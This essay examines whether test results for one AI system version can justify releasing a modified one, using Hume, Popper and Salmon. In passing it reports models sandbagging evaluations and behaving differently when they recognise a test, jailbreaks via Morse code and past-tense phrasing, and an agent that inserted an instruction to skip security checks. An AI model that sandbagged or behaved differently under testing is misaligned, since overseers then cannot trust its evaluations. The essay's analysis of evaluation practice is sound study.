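# Whether past evaluation results can justify deploying a changed AI system

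## The inference from old test results to a new release

An AI assistant in public use is usually one version in a series. Its developer tests a version, releases it, and then keeps changing it, with more training, new instructions or a connection to a customer's files. After each change, somebody has to decide whether to release the new version, and most of the available evidence concerns the previous one. How much that evidence shows about the new version is partly an engineering question. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have also debated the broader question of what observed cases can show about unobserved ones.

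An *evaluation* is a test, run under stated conditions, of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare. In its glossary, a *model* is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and its *weights* are the numbers, adjusted in training, that store what it has learned. A *system*, which is all that users interact with, combines one or more models with the other parts needed for practical use, such as a chat window. Here, *version A* is the system that the developer evaluated, and *version B* is the modified system now being considered for release. The *record* is everything the developer has learned from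 testing and running the earlier versions.

### What a pass means

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Safety tests often check for a capability that nobody wants the system to have, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, so the system passes by failing the task. A pass is hard to interpret because a system can have a capability (competence) without showing it (performance), a distinction the same paper draws. Poor performance is good evidence of missing competence only if the evaluators did everything they could to draw the ability out. Experimenters have also observed models doing worse on evaluations than they are able to, which Bengio and colleagues call "sandbagging".

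Behavioural tests, also called propensity tests, measure how a system tends to act when it has several options. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives flattery of the user, deception and bias as typical targets. A system passes if it misbehaves no more often than a set limit across a chosen set of situations. An evaluator could in principle look for the tendency inside the model, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody understands the internals well enough, so practically all useful assessments consist of watching outputs. Developers need both capability tests and behavioural tests because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains, a dangerous capability leads to harm only to the degree that the system is inclined to use it.

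Tests of safeguards differ from other tests because they examine a protective barrier, such as a filter on answers or a rule that bans abusive accounts. The usual test is an attack by a "red team", people paid to get past the safeguard. A pass means that attackers with a stated amount of skill, time and access did not get through, or got through only after a long enough time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), capability tests can be enough to support the argument for safety if the model lacks the dangerous capability altogether. If the model has it, the argument rests on how well the safeguards hold under attack. The red team gets extra advantages, since a real attacker might put in far more effort than a hired one. According to the paper, red-teaming can measure how hard the dangerous capability is to reach, but estimating overall risk from that still needs research.

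Sometimes nobody tests the safeguards as a whole. In the worked example of *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer switches off account bans during the main test, because attackers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results become erratic. Instead, the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team tries to get round the identity checks to find out how much time a ban should add. The developer then calculates the figure for the complete set of safeguards rather than measuring it directly. Evaluators may also relax safeguards on purpose to see behaviour that the safeguards would otherwise suppress, as Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation*. The evaluated system can therefore differ from the released one even before anybody modifies it.

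### What can change between versions

*Modification* means any change to the weights, instructions, tools, safeguards, serving software or conditions of use. Most of these leave the weights unchanged.

| Modification | What the developer does | Do the model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Trains the model on additional data or with new rewards | Yes |
| Compression | Rounds the weights or removes some of them, to make the model cheaper to run | Yes, often with no new training |
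| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each user's request | No |
| Tools | Connects the model to web search, a code interpreter or a store of memories | No |
| Serving software | Replaces the programs that run the model on the company's machines | No |
| Filters | Retunes the separate programs that screen requests and answers | No |
| Users | Opens the system to a new profession, country or age group | No |

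The evidence is against assuming that a system's old test results still hold because its weights have not changed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared measured safety across test formats and found differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points. It concludes that tests which send questions straight to the model mischaracterise the safety of models that will work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer cannot correct for this with a fixed allowance, because results in one format do not predict how large the difference will be in another.

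*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a deployed system may acquire tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. They remain true of the system as it was tested, but they don't cover what was added. New users can also make earlier findings incomplete, even without a technical change, because whether an answer is safe depends on who asked and why. *Safe for Whom?* argues that most evaluations leave out this context.

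Some changes are made by AI systems rather than by the developer's staff. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows. It describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one AI agent rewrites another. They planted tasks with faulty security certificates, which programs use to check that they have reached the right website. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further development on a clean set of tasks. A reviewer who checked only whether the latest round of development had gone well would have missed this inherited flaw.

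### Assistant A and assistant B

In the example used from here on, a developer knows that assistant A fails on 1 request in 10,000. A failure is an answer that the developer's own rules class as harmful. A's *failure probability*, the chance that it fails on one randomly drawn request, is therefore 0.0001. The developer trains A for another month and calls the result B. The developer can now release B, test B first, or keep A.

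If users send a million requests a day, A produces about 100 failures a day. B will produce about 10 if the extra training has cut the failure probability to 1 in 100,000, or about 1,000 if the training has raised it to 1 in 1,000. Testing would help distinguish these cases, but it takes time because failures are rare. At A's rate, 10,000 test requests produce one failure on average. If B is the better assistant, each day of delay leads to about 90 failures that the developer could have avoided.

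Saying that the developer "knows" this about A is a simplification, since a real developer has only an estimate from test samples and usage logs. It is useful because it removes most of the uncertainty about A and lets us consider the question about B separately.

### Four steps and three gaps

The reasoning that would justify releasing B at once goes like this:

1. Version A passed its evaluations.
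2. Version B is version A with a modification.
3. So version B will behave acceptably.
4. So releasing version B is rational.

Steps 1 and 2 report checkable facts, step 3 is a prediction, and step 4 is a judgement about what to do. No developer would publish the argument in such a bare form, and companies and regulators have written rules about which old results may count that add many conditions to it. The bare form makes it easier to see where the argument needs support.

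Applying test results to a release requires inference even for version A, before any modification, because evaluators try a finite set of requests and users send others. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around safety training, and Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A random sample of real requests supports an estimate for the rest, provided that the system treats test requests like any others. This has become harder to assume because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and some behave differently when they do.

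Even perfect knowledge of A's failure probability does not by itself establish B's. The developer also needs a *bridging premise*, a further claim that links the two, such as that a month of this sort of training does not raise the failure probability. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) studies this kind of inference under the name *projection*, the extension of a result from specified observed cases to unobserved ones. His main point is that good evidence for each of two links in a chain of inference is not yet good evidence for the whole chain. The developer may have excellent evidence that A rarely fails and that the extra training made B better at mathematics, but together these findings do not show how often B fails. His example from practice is legal research software. Vendors advertised their tools as free of invented content because the tools grounded their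 answers in retrieved documents, but a later independent measurement found invented content on more than 17% of queries.

The last gap is between a belief about B and the decision to release it. Even if the developer knew that B fails on exactly 1 request in 10,000, as A does, the decision would still depend on how serious a failure would be, what B does better than A, and who bears the harm. The same failure rate might be tolerable in a program that drafts party invitations but not in one that suggests drug doses. Evaluations don't determine how to weigh these factors, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating the risks that a developer decides to accept before a release.

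### Deduction, induction and Hume's problem

In a *deduction*, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. The drawback, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon explains in *The Problem of Induction*, is that the conclusion contains nothing that the premises did not already contain. An *induction* goes beyond its premises, from the observed to the unobserved, so its conclusion can be false even when every premise is true.

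Salmon gives the example of someone drawing balls from an urn and finding that all the black ones drawn taste of licorice. The conclusion that all the black balls in the urn taste of licorice is inductive, since someone may have dropped in a black marble. Adding the premise that any two balls in the urn with the same colour also have the same flavour makes the inference deductive. The risk then lies entirely in the new premise, which nobody has established.

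A developer can add a premise that links the old system's test results to the new release. If system A fails on 1 request in 10,000, and the training that turned A into B never raises the failure probability, it follows deductively that B fails no more often than A. But the developer now has to defend the claim about training, presumably by pointing to earlier training runs that did no harm, and that argument is again an inference from past cases to a new one.

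If anything justifies such an argument, it is an *inductive principle*, a rule that lets observed cases count as reasons for claims about unobserved ones. David Hume asked in 1748 what could support a rule like that. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he wrote that past experience gives certain information about the objects and the period it covered, and asked why anyone should extend it "to future times, and to other objects", which may only look similar. His example was bread, which had nourished him before. Both parts of the quoted phrase apply to the release decision, because tomorrow's requests to A belong to future times and B is another object that looks like A.

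Hume answers with a dilemma, which Henderson sets out in *The Problem of Induction*, her entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Inferences from past to future presuppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and an argument for that presupposition would have to come from either pure reasoning or experience. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow but tastes of salt. An argument from experience would be circular, because all such arguments already assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Salmon compares this to a crystal gazer who looks into his ball to find out whether crystal gazing works.

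Philosophers still disagree about what follows from this. Hume thought that only "a fool or madman" would refuse to be guided by experience. Henderson notes that some recent commentators take Hume to have shown only that no chain of reasoning underlies induction, a weaker claim than that induction is unjustified. Karl Popper proposed to do without induction altogether, so he treated a passed test as *corroboration*, a report on how a hypothesis has held up so far.

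Hume's problem applies equally to all three of the developer's options. A developer who keeps A assumes that A will go on failing at its old rate, and one who tests B first assumes that B's test results will hold after release. A general doubt about induction therefore gives no reason to prefer the old assistant to the new one. Anybody who thinks B is the riskier choice must be relying on a more specific belief about what a month of training can do to a model.

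## Popper: a passed test reports past performance

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued in *Logik der Forschung* (1935, later published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*) that science could do without induction. On his account, scientists propose a general hypothesis, deduce predictions from it, and try hard to show that the predictions are false. Every inference here is deductive. Passing these tests shows that a hypothesis has survived so far, but Popper denied that anyone could use this to predict how it will do next.

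### One counterexample and any number of passes

*Rational Prediction* (Salmon, 1981) describes a physicist on a plane waiting for take-off who asked a boy holding a helium balloon what it would do when the plane accelerated. The boy thought it would move towards the back of the cabin. The physicist said it would move forward, and a stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong. The balloon moved forward, and the physicist won the bet.

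Until then, someone might have believed that everything free to move in an accelerating plane moves backwards. If that were true, the balloon would have moved backwards. It didn't, so we can deduce that the generalisation is false. But a thousand suitcases sliding backwards would not have proved the generalisation true, because the next object might have been a balloon.

A developer's claim that assistant A never explains how to make a nerve agent is a generalisation of the same form. A million refusals do not prove it, because one such explanation would still refute it.

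Many safety claims allow some failures, so no single observation can contradict them. Even if A's failure probability is 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 requests could produce ten failures. The chance of ten or more is roughly 1 in 9 million, so a sensible developer who saw ten would give up the claim, although logic alone doesn't require it. Popper concluded that scientists can test a statistical hypothesis only if they adopt a rule about which results count as refuting it. Two developers with the same data but different rules could therefore disagree about whether a system had failed.

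### Why Popper rejected induction

Popper accepted Hume's argument but described the problem as an infinite regress instead of a circle. Suppose a developer relies on the rule that versions which pass the evaluations behave well in use. The rule isn't a truth of logic, since a version could pass and then behave badly. If the developer defends it by saying it has worked for every version so far, that defence needs a further rule, such as that release rules that have worked so far will keep working. The further rule needs its own defence, and so on without end. The only alternative Popper saw was to accept some rule about the world as valid before any experience, as Immanuel Kant had done, and he thought Kant's attempt had failed.

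Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, traces Popper's choice of a regress argument to the logic of the time. Bertrand Russell had examined how circular self-reference produces contradictions, as in "This sentence is false", and had proposed a language that ruled out such sentences. Popper did not want critics to dismiss his argument as another puzzle about self-reference.

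Popper also argued that using an inductive principle would eventually refute it. If scientists use the principle to derive a theory from sound observations, and the theory turns out to be false, the principle must also be false. Science has discarded many theories, so any testable principle would have been refuted long ago. Likewise, the first version that passed its evaluations and then did harm would refute the developer's release rule. However, this argument works only against principles that guarantee their conclusions. One harmful version would not refute a rule that passing versions *usually* behave well.

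Popper had two replies to the weaker kind of rule. First, he argued that the regress comes back, because "usually" is still a claim about versions nobody has seen. Second, he argued that people who look for probable hypotheses end up with uninformative ones. For example, the strict claim that A never gives a harmful answer implies the lenient claim that A gives one to at most 1 request in 100, so no evidence could make the strict claim more probable than the lenient one. Someone who wanted only high probability would keep weakening the claim until it had no content left. Popper wanted scientists to prefer strict claims because they are easier to refute.

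The second reply is less convincing for a release decision than for physics. If the lenient claim is good enough for the intended use, a developer may reasonably care more about how probable it is than about how bold it is.

Norton considers Popper's response to Hume more rigorous than those of his contemporaries but mistaken, because scientists constantly argue from evidence to theory. Norton's example is the US National Academy of Sciences, which had to defend the theory of evolution against religious critics in the decades around 2000. Some of these critics used Popper's standard, complaining that the theory made too few predictions to count as science. The Academy looked for predictions to offer them, but it mainly argued from fossils, shared anatomy and DNA that species have common ancestors. If Norton is right, Popper's theory leaves out much of what scientists do with evidence. That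 suggests something is wrong with the regress argument, although it does not answer it.

### Corroboration and severe tests

Popper offered *corroboration* in place of proof or probability. Corroboration is an appraisal of how well a hypothesis has stood up to severe tests by a given date. Fitting the existing evidence isn't enough, because anyone can invent any number of hypotheses that fit it. The tests must be sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis, and a *severe test* is one that the hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Norton describes the example that most impressed Popper, Einstein's general theory of relativity. The theory predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and a different result would have counted against the theory.

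The number of passed tests is therefore a poor measure of corroboration. People have seen far more black crows than the physicist Robert Millikan made measurements of the electron's charge, yet Popper considered Millikan's value better corroborated than the hypothesis that all crows are black, because an exact number can be wrong in many more ways. Popper gave palm readers no credit for their successes because their predictions are so vague that they would probably come true anyway. An evaluation that checks whether an assistant is "broadly responsible" would have the same weakness.

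Popper also thought that repeating a test soon adds little, while a test in a new area can add a great deal. The system that gave bomb-making instructions in Morse code might have passed any number of further tests in plain English.

### Two tests with the same result

In 1935 Popper thought that nobody could put a number on corroboration. He later changed his mind and proposed formulas with three ingredients: the hypothesis *h*, the test result *e*, and the background knowledge *b*, which is everything the tester takes for granted during the test. Write p(e|hb) for the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and p(e|b) for its probability on the background knowledge alone. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, a later collection of essays, he measured the severity of a test, considered as support for the hypothesis, in two ways:

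S = (p(e|hb) − p(e|b)) / (p(e|hb) + p(e|b))

S′ = p(e|hb) / p(e|b)

Both measures are higher when the result would be more surprising without the hypothesis, and they always rank tests in the same order. S lies between −1 and 1. It is zero if the hypothesis makes no difference to the probability of the result, and negative if the result counts against the hypothesis. In an appendix to the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper defined the degree of corroboration by a similar formula:

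C = (p(e|hb) − p(e|b)) / (p(e|hb) − p(eh|b) + p(e|b))

The extra term, p(eh|b), is the probability, before the test, that the hypothesis is true and the result occurs. Popper held that a universal law has a probability of zero in a large enough universe. If so, the extra term is zero and C equals S.

Now suppose that a developer runs one of two tests on assistant B. A safe system would pass either test with probability 0.99.

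| | Weak test | Severe test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass if B is safe | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a pass on background knowledge alone | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| S after a pass | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| S′ after a pass | 1.04 | 2.48 |
| S after a failure | −0.67 | −0.97 |

A pass on the weak test provides almost no support, because the developer expected a pass anyway. A failure on the same test is strong evidence against B, because a safe system would fail only 1 time in 100. Popper's asymmetry between passing and failing therefore holds in a milder form when the test involves chance.

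A developer could easily run a weak test without noticing. Suppose B gets 100 random requests and passes if none of its answers is harmful. If B fails on 1 request in 10,000, as A does, it has a 99% chance of passing. If it fails ten times as often, it still has a 90% chance. A developer who thinks these two failure rates equally likely should therefore expect B to pass with about 95% probability. If the test instead used 10,000 requests and allowed up to four harmful answers, B would pass more than 99% of the time at the lower failure rate and only about 3% of the time at the higher one.

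For this longer test, p(e|b) depends on how likely the developer thought the good B was beforehand. It is 0.51 if the developer considered the good B and the bad B equally likely, and 0.40 if the developer gave the good B a 38% chance. Popper's formula therefore makes the same test more severe for a tester who has more doubts about B, which is awkward for a measure he presented as objective. The philosopher Deborah Mayo later based an account of severity on how the test would probably have turned out if the hypothesis were false.

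Training can also make a severe test weak. If the developer keeps training B until it passes a particular test, a pass is nearly certain whether or not B is safe, so S is close to zero. The same happens if the test questions and their approved answers get into the training data. If the developer reports only that B passed, readers can't tell how much the pass should count.

### Why corroboration has a date

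A hypothesis can gain or lose corroboration as people carry out more tests, so Popper attached a date to every appraisal. If hypothesis A passes every test up to 1 October and then fails one on 2 October, "A passes every test" is false, but "A had passed every test by 1 October" is still true. Since nothing that happens on 2 October can make the dated statement false, it entails nothing about what will happen that day.

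Popper drew this conclusion himself in a passage of his autobiography that Salmon quotes. He called the degree of corroboration "a critical report on the quality of past performance" and added that "it could not be used to predict future performance". The hypothesis entails predictions, including that A will resist tomorrow's attacks, but its degree of corroboration gives no assurance that they are true. Popper still advised people to act on the best-tested hypothesis, and Salmon objected that Popper had given them no reason to.

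In Popper's terms, a developer's evaluation report lists past attempts to show that the system is unsafe and records when each was made and how rigorous it was. The report can be entirely accurate without establishing what the system will do after release.

### When a system fails its evaluation

A failed test refutes a safety claim only if the test worked properly, even though a failure seems to settle more than a pass does. Suppose A's developer claims that A never explains how to make a nerve agent, and an automatic grader then flags one of A's answers as such an explanation. The developer had expected no flag because it believed the claim and also assumed that the grader classifies answers correctly, that the tester was connected to A rather than an unfinished copy, and that the safeguards were on. The flag shows that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which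 one.

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Salmon accepts that it can be hard to tell whether an observation is a genuine counterexample, but argues that a genuine one still deductively refutes the generalisation.

Popper did not regard observation reports as certain either. He argued that even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone can see, because calling something water implies how it would behave in further tests. He proposed testing the report. In the nerve agent case, a chemist could read the flagged answer and an engineer could repeat the request on a system with confirmed settings. Popper treated a refutation as final once other people could repeat it and had tested it well. He also wanted scientists to use as few auxiliary hypotheses as possible, which should discourage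 a developer from blaming the grader without checking it.

Passes depend on the same assumptions. A model can pass because the grader overlooks harmful answers, or because the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Developers have a much stronger motive to look for faults in the setup after a failure than after a pass, so mistakes that favour release are more likely to go unnoticed.

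If company policy is to release only systems whose safety claims have survived testing, the developer can block the release after a failed test, even if no one has found the fault. But a refutation also describes only past behavior. It shows that A does not always refuse, but it doesn't predict that A will give a similar answer again. Someone who withholds A because it would probably repeat the mistake is reasoning inductively, as much as someone who releases it because it passed.

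Retraining A does not rescue the old claim. Popper allowed later results to turn a positive degree of corroboration into a negative one, but never the reverse. A claim about the retrained system is a new hypothesis and needs its own tests. Similarly, he argued that Einstein's theory of light particles could be well corroborated even though Newton's related theory had failed.

### Which hypothesis has the developer tested?

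Assistant B raises the same difficulty even if A has never failed, because "A resists every attack" is a hypothesis about A alone. On Popper's account, the bridging premise would be a wider hypothesis, such as "every version our training process produces resists every attack". Popper would have approved of its boldness, because it rules out more and so is easier to refute. But he also pointed out that a highly testable hypothesis may have little corroboration if it has not been tested much.

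Popper showed that a universal hypothesis that has passed *n* severe tests and failed none has a degree of corroboration of n/(n + 2), if every number of passes from 0 to *n* was equally likely beforehand. Suppose the developer has made five versions, ending with A, and each resisted 10,000 attacks. The hypothesis about A has passed 10,000 tests, so its degree of corroboration is 0.9998. For the hypothesis about the training process, each version counts as one test, so *n* is 5 and the figure is about 0.71. Another million attacks on A would not raise it, because they would not add a version.

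The 0.71 is not the probability that B will resist attacks. Popper called this method very crude for most scientific theories, and here it treats a small change to the instructions and a month of training as equally good tests. Under his rule about new areas, five nearly identical versions should count for less than five very different ones.

If the developer ever had to hold back a version because it was unsafe, that version refutes the hypothesis that the training process always yields safe versions. A more cautious hypothesis, that every version which passes the evaluations is safe in use, may still stand. The developer can test it only by releasing versions that passed and watching what happens. It entails nothing about B until B has passed the evaluations, so it gives the developer no grounds for skipping them.

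A perfect record is also compatible with the hypothesis that every version up to A resists all attacks and every later version, including B, gives way. This hypothesis implies the same results for the five versions so far as the hypothesis that all versions resist. The values of p(e|hb) and p(e|b) are therefore the same for both, and so is S. Popper could have excluded such a hypothesis from physics, because he required natural laws to hold at all times and places. But a claim about one company's training process is not a natural law, and it could stop being true after a month of new training.

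## Salmon: acting on test results needs an inductive principle

Popper advised people to act on the best-tested hypothesis, although he accepted that its past results could not predict how it would do next. Between 1965 and 1981, Salmon repeatedly asked what justified this advice. The same question applies to a developer who treats a passed test as a reason to release a system.

### The dilemma of 1968

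At a 1965 colloquium in London (proceedings published in 1968), Salmon presented a dilemma for Popper. Either science as Popper described it relies on induction, or it has no *predictive content*, meaning it entails nothing about future events. Popper could not admit to induction without giving up his claim to have solved Hume's problem. But a science without predictive content would be useless to a navigator who needs the time of the next high tide.

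In *The Problem of Induction*, Salmon uses ravens to show how little we can deduce from passed tests. If "All ravens are black" has survived every test anyone can think of, we can deduce only that nobody has observed a raven of another colour. A list of the ravens people have observed would contain more information. Similarly, "no test has refuted the claim that A is safe" contains less information than A's test log.

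Popper avoided this emptiness by adding corroboration, which lets scientists choose one unrefuted hypothesis over another. But the chosen hypothesis goes beyond the observations, so it can be false even if every observation is correct. Salmon therefore considered the choice an induction, even if Popper didn't call it one: "Modus tollens without corroboration is empty; modus tollens with corroboration is induction." (*Modus tollens* is the deductive step from a false prediction to the falsity of the hypothesis that implied it.) *Introductory Essay* (Hitchcock, 2017), the preface to a new edition of Salmon's book on scientific inference, adds that the position without corroboration is even worse than empty, because Popper treated observation reports as fallible too, so even the list of ravens would lack support.

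Popper and his colleague John Watkins answered the dilemma by arguing that theories are general statements, which together with facts about the present entail a great deal about the future. Only statements about how well a theory is corroborated lack predictive content. On this view, science therefore has plenty of predictive content without needing induction. In 1974 Popper remarked that Salmon had understood him "fairly well", and endorsed the reply that Watkins had published in the 1968 proceedings.

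Salmon had assumed that a degree of corroboration must be partly an estimate of future performance, because Popper used it to choose theories to act on. He accepted that he had misread Popper on this point, and in *Rational Prediction* he used the correction as a premise in a new argument.

### The argument of *Rational Prediction*

Salmon begins by distinguishing predictions made out of curiosity, to test a theory, and to decide what to do. A tester does not need the prediction to come true, since a false one can be more informative. If an engineer predicts that B will refuse a harmful request in Morse code, and B answers it, the engineer has learned something valuable. But if a manager released B because of the same prediction, B's answer is a serious problem.

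For predictions of the practical kind, the argument runs as follows:

1. Observation reports, including test results, concern the past and present. By themselves they entail nothing about the future.
2. To deduce a prediction, we have to add a general premise, such as "every version that our training process produces refuses harmful requests".
3. Observation refutes some general premises but leaves endlessly many unrefuted, and these conflict about the future. Someone who could pick freely among them could predict anything at all.
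4. A prediction is therefore rational only if we have a rational basis for choosing its general premise.
5. Popper's basis for choosing is corroboration, which by his own account only reports past performance.
6. So corroboration gives us no reason to expect truer predictions from one unrefuted premise than from another, and no reason to prefer it when we have to act.

Popper agreed with everything up to step 5. He disputed only step 6, because he thought corroboration could justify a preference without predicting anything. Salmon objects that Popper gives no rational basis at all for preferring either prediction. He says explicitly that he isn't asking Popper to tell us for sure which one will come true.

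Some decisions are hard to make without such a basis. The scientists who built the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction before they started it. Hitchcock gives the example of the Curiosity rover, which NASA landed on Mars in August 2012. Its engineers had to know at launch, nine months earlier, where Mars would be, and they had to design a new landing procedure that they couldn't test on Earth, where the air is much denser and gravity is stronger. They relied on well-tested physics rather than a horoscope. Salmon's question is why that was the rational choice if the tests had no bearing on what would happen next.

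Norton, who thinks Salmon found a fatal gap in Popper's theory, applies the point to climate policy. Scientists warn that continued emissions will cause further warming and want governments to act. They would struggle to persuade anyone if all they could say for their models was that nobody had refuted them yet.

Norton also argues that Popper needs rational prediction earlier, to decide whether a test was severe. A developer who sets p(e|b), the probability of a pass on background knowledge alone, at 0.40 is stating what people should expect from B if they do not assume that it is safe. If Popper answered that the tester merely takes the background knowledge for granted while running the test, the degree of corroboration would depend on an assumption the tester has given no reason to accept.

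### Two hypotheses that fit the same record

In the rest of this section, an assistant is safe if it fails on at most 1 request in 10,000. The developer has thoroughly tested A, which is safe, but has not tested B. The results so far fit both "A and B are safe" and "A is safe, but B is not". These hypotheses differ only about B, so no result from A could count for one and against the other.

Popper's advice to prefer the best-tested hypothesis doesn't settle the choice here, because the hypotheses are equally well tested. His preference for bolder hypotheses would break the tie in favour of release. A failure probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the claim that B's is at most 0.0001 rules out nearly every value, while the claim that it is higher rules out hardly any. But the boldness of the claim that B is safe doesn't make B more likely to be safe. A pessimist could also restore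 the tie by making an equally exact claim, such as that B's failure probability lies between 0.0010 and 0.0011.

Suppose the developer now gives B the test of 10,000 requests described earlier, which a safe B would nearly always pass and a B that fails ten times as often as A would nearly always fail. If B passes, "A and B are safe" becomes much better corroborated than its rival. Popper's advice then has a definite result. But there is another hypothesis that fits the new evidence just as well:

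| Hypothesis | A's tests | B's tests | B after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are safe | Pass | Pass | Safe |
| A is safe, B is not | Pass | Probably fail | Unsafe |
| A is safe, and B is safe only during tests | Pass | Pass | Unsafe |

The hypothesis in the last row is plausible, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The developer could release B to a few users without announcing it and watch what happens. A good result would count against the hypothesis that B is safe only during tests, but not against the hypothesis that B is safe until the end of the trial and unsafe afterwards. Whenever the developer stops testing, the results will not have refuted the hypothesis that B becomes unsafe the next day, so step 3 has an endless supply of unrefuted premises.

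Most of these hypotheses are silly, and a sensible developer would ignore them. Salmon would agree, but he argues that we need a reason to ignore them. The test results can't provide one, because each of these hypotheses implies those same results.

### Watkins: "nothing else to go on"

Watkins agrees that the best hypothesis for a theoretical scientist may not be the best for someone who has to act. In the 1968 reply that Salmon quotes, he points out that a practical choice also depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. To set this aside, he imagines an agent facing two incompatible hypotheses whose outcomes are equally balanced. The agent cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a way of acting. Watkins concludes that choosing the better corroborated hypothesis would be rational, because the agent has "nothing else to go on".

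Salmon replies that the agent has many other ways to choose. The agent could flip a coin, pick the hypothesis with fewer characters, or pick the one that comes first alphabetically. Under either of the last two rules, our developer would release B, because "A and B are safe" is shorter than "A is safe, B is not" and comes before it alphabetically. Rewording the pessimistic hypothesis as "Only A is safe" would make it the shorter one.

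Nobody should release an AI system on the basis of a character count. Watkins presumably meant that the agent has no other *rational* basis for choosing. But then he has assumed that corroboration is a rational basis, which is what he needed to show. Even if every other method were irrational, corroboration might be irrational too.

Corroboration, unlike the number of characters, concerns whether a hypothesis is true, and one could defend Watkins on that ground. But surviving severe tests shows only that the hypothesis was right about the cases people checked. To treat this as a sign that it will be right about the cases they haven't checked, we need the inductive step that Watkins wanted to avoid.

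Release decisions also rarely meet Watkins's condition that the outcomes balance. In the running example, releasing B prevents 90 failures a day if B is the good version, but causes 900 extra failures a day if it is the bad one. If only the number of failures matters, the developer should release B untested only if the probability that B is the good version exceeds 900/990, or about 91%. A degree of corroboration can't supply this probability, because Popper insisted that the two are different.

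### Popper: do not rely, but prefer

In his book *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper defended practical belief in the results of science by saying that nothing is more rational than critical discussion, which is the method of science. Salmon thought this missed the question. A sceptic who follows Hume holds that all methods of prediction are equally unfounded. If that were right, no method would be more rational than science, but no method would be more rational than reading Chinese fortune cookies either. To answer the sceptic, Popper would have had to show that science is more rational than the cookies.

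In his replies to critics, published in 1974, Popper split the practical problem into which theory we should *rely* on when we act and which we should *prefer* as a basis for action. He answered that we should rely on no theory, because nobody can show that any theory is true. He thought we should still prefer the best-tested theory, because we have to choose and it appears the best so far in light of critical discussion.

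People can sensibly act on a claim without relying on it completely. A developer might release B but watch it closely because they doubt that it is safe. But the developer still has to choose between releasing B and keeping A, and Popper's answer makes that choice depend on which claim is "best". Salmon argues that severe tests and critical discussion might identify the theory that best explains what we already know, but that Popper gave no reason to think the same theory would be best for making practical predictions.

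Salmon felt his questions were being evaded. When he asked how scientists choose between theories, the answer was that they look at how well the theories have withstood tests. When he asked whether this was induction, the answer was no, because it concerned only the past. But when he asked which theory to use for predictions about the future, the answer was the one that had withstood the tests best.

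Popper tried again by turning from theories to decisions. He argued that a rational person wants a proposal to survive the toughest possible criticism, and that critics will use the best-tested theories, so a proposal that ignores those theories won't survive. He anticipated the question of why critics should use them, and compared criticising a plan from the standpoint of modern medicine with criticising it from that of phrenology, which judged character from the shape of the skull. He wrote that choosing between these standpoints is itself a practical decision, and that the rational choice is to adopt critical methods that have withstood severe criticism.

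Salmon objected that Popper could not defend his method by saying it had withstood criticism, because the method itself was under criticism. A company's release board could face the same problem. Suppose it rejects a plan to launch B because the plan ignores a failed test, and the product manager asks why a failure last week should affect a launch next week. If the board answers that its way of reviewing launches has held up well under past scrutiny, it cites another past record without explaining why past records matter.

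### Predictive content and predictive import

In his 1968 reply to Watkins, Salmon wrote that corroboration has *predictive import* in practical decisions. Popper protested that theories have predictive import but statements about their corroboration have none. The two men meant different things by the word. Popper used "import" to mean what I have been calling content, and Salmon also uses it that way early in his 1981 paper.

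Later in that paper, Salmon distinguishes predictive content from predictive import. A statement has predictive content if it entails something about the future. Something has predictive import if it affects which predictions people make or act on, even if it entails nothing. His example is a "No smoking, please" notice, which entails nothing because it is a request, but may well keep a room free of smoke. The notice differs from corroboration because it changes what happens, whereas corroboration changes what people expect to happen. But the example still shows that a sentence with no predictive content can affect the future.

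A developer's release process has the same structure. The report that B has passed all its tests has no predictive content. Neither does the company's rule, "Release any version that has passed all its tests", since it is an instruction and cannot be true or false. Yet when the staff apply the rule to the report, B starts answering a million requests a day. The rule gives the report its predictive import, so judging whether the release is rational requires examining the rule.

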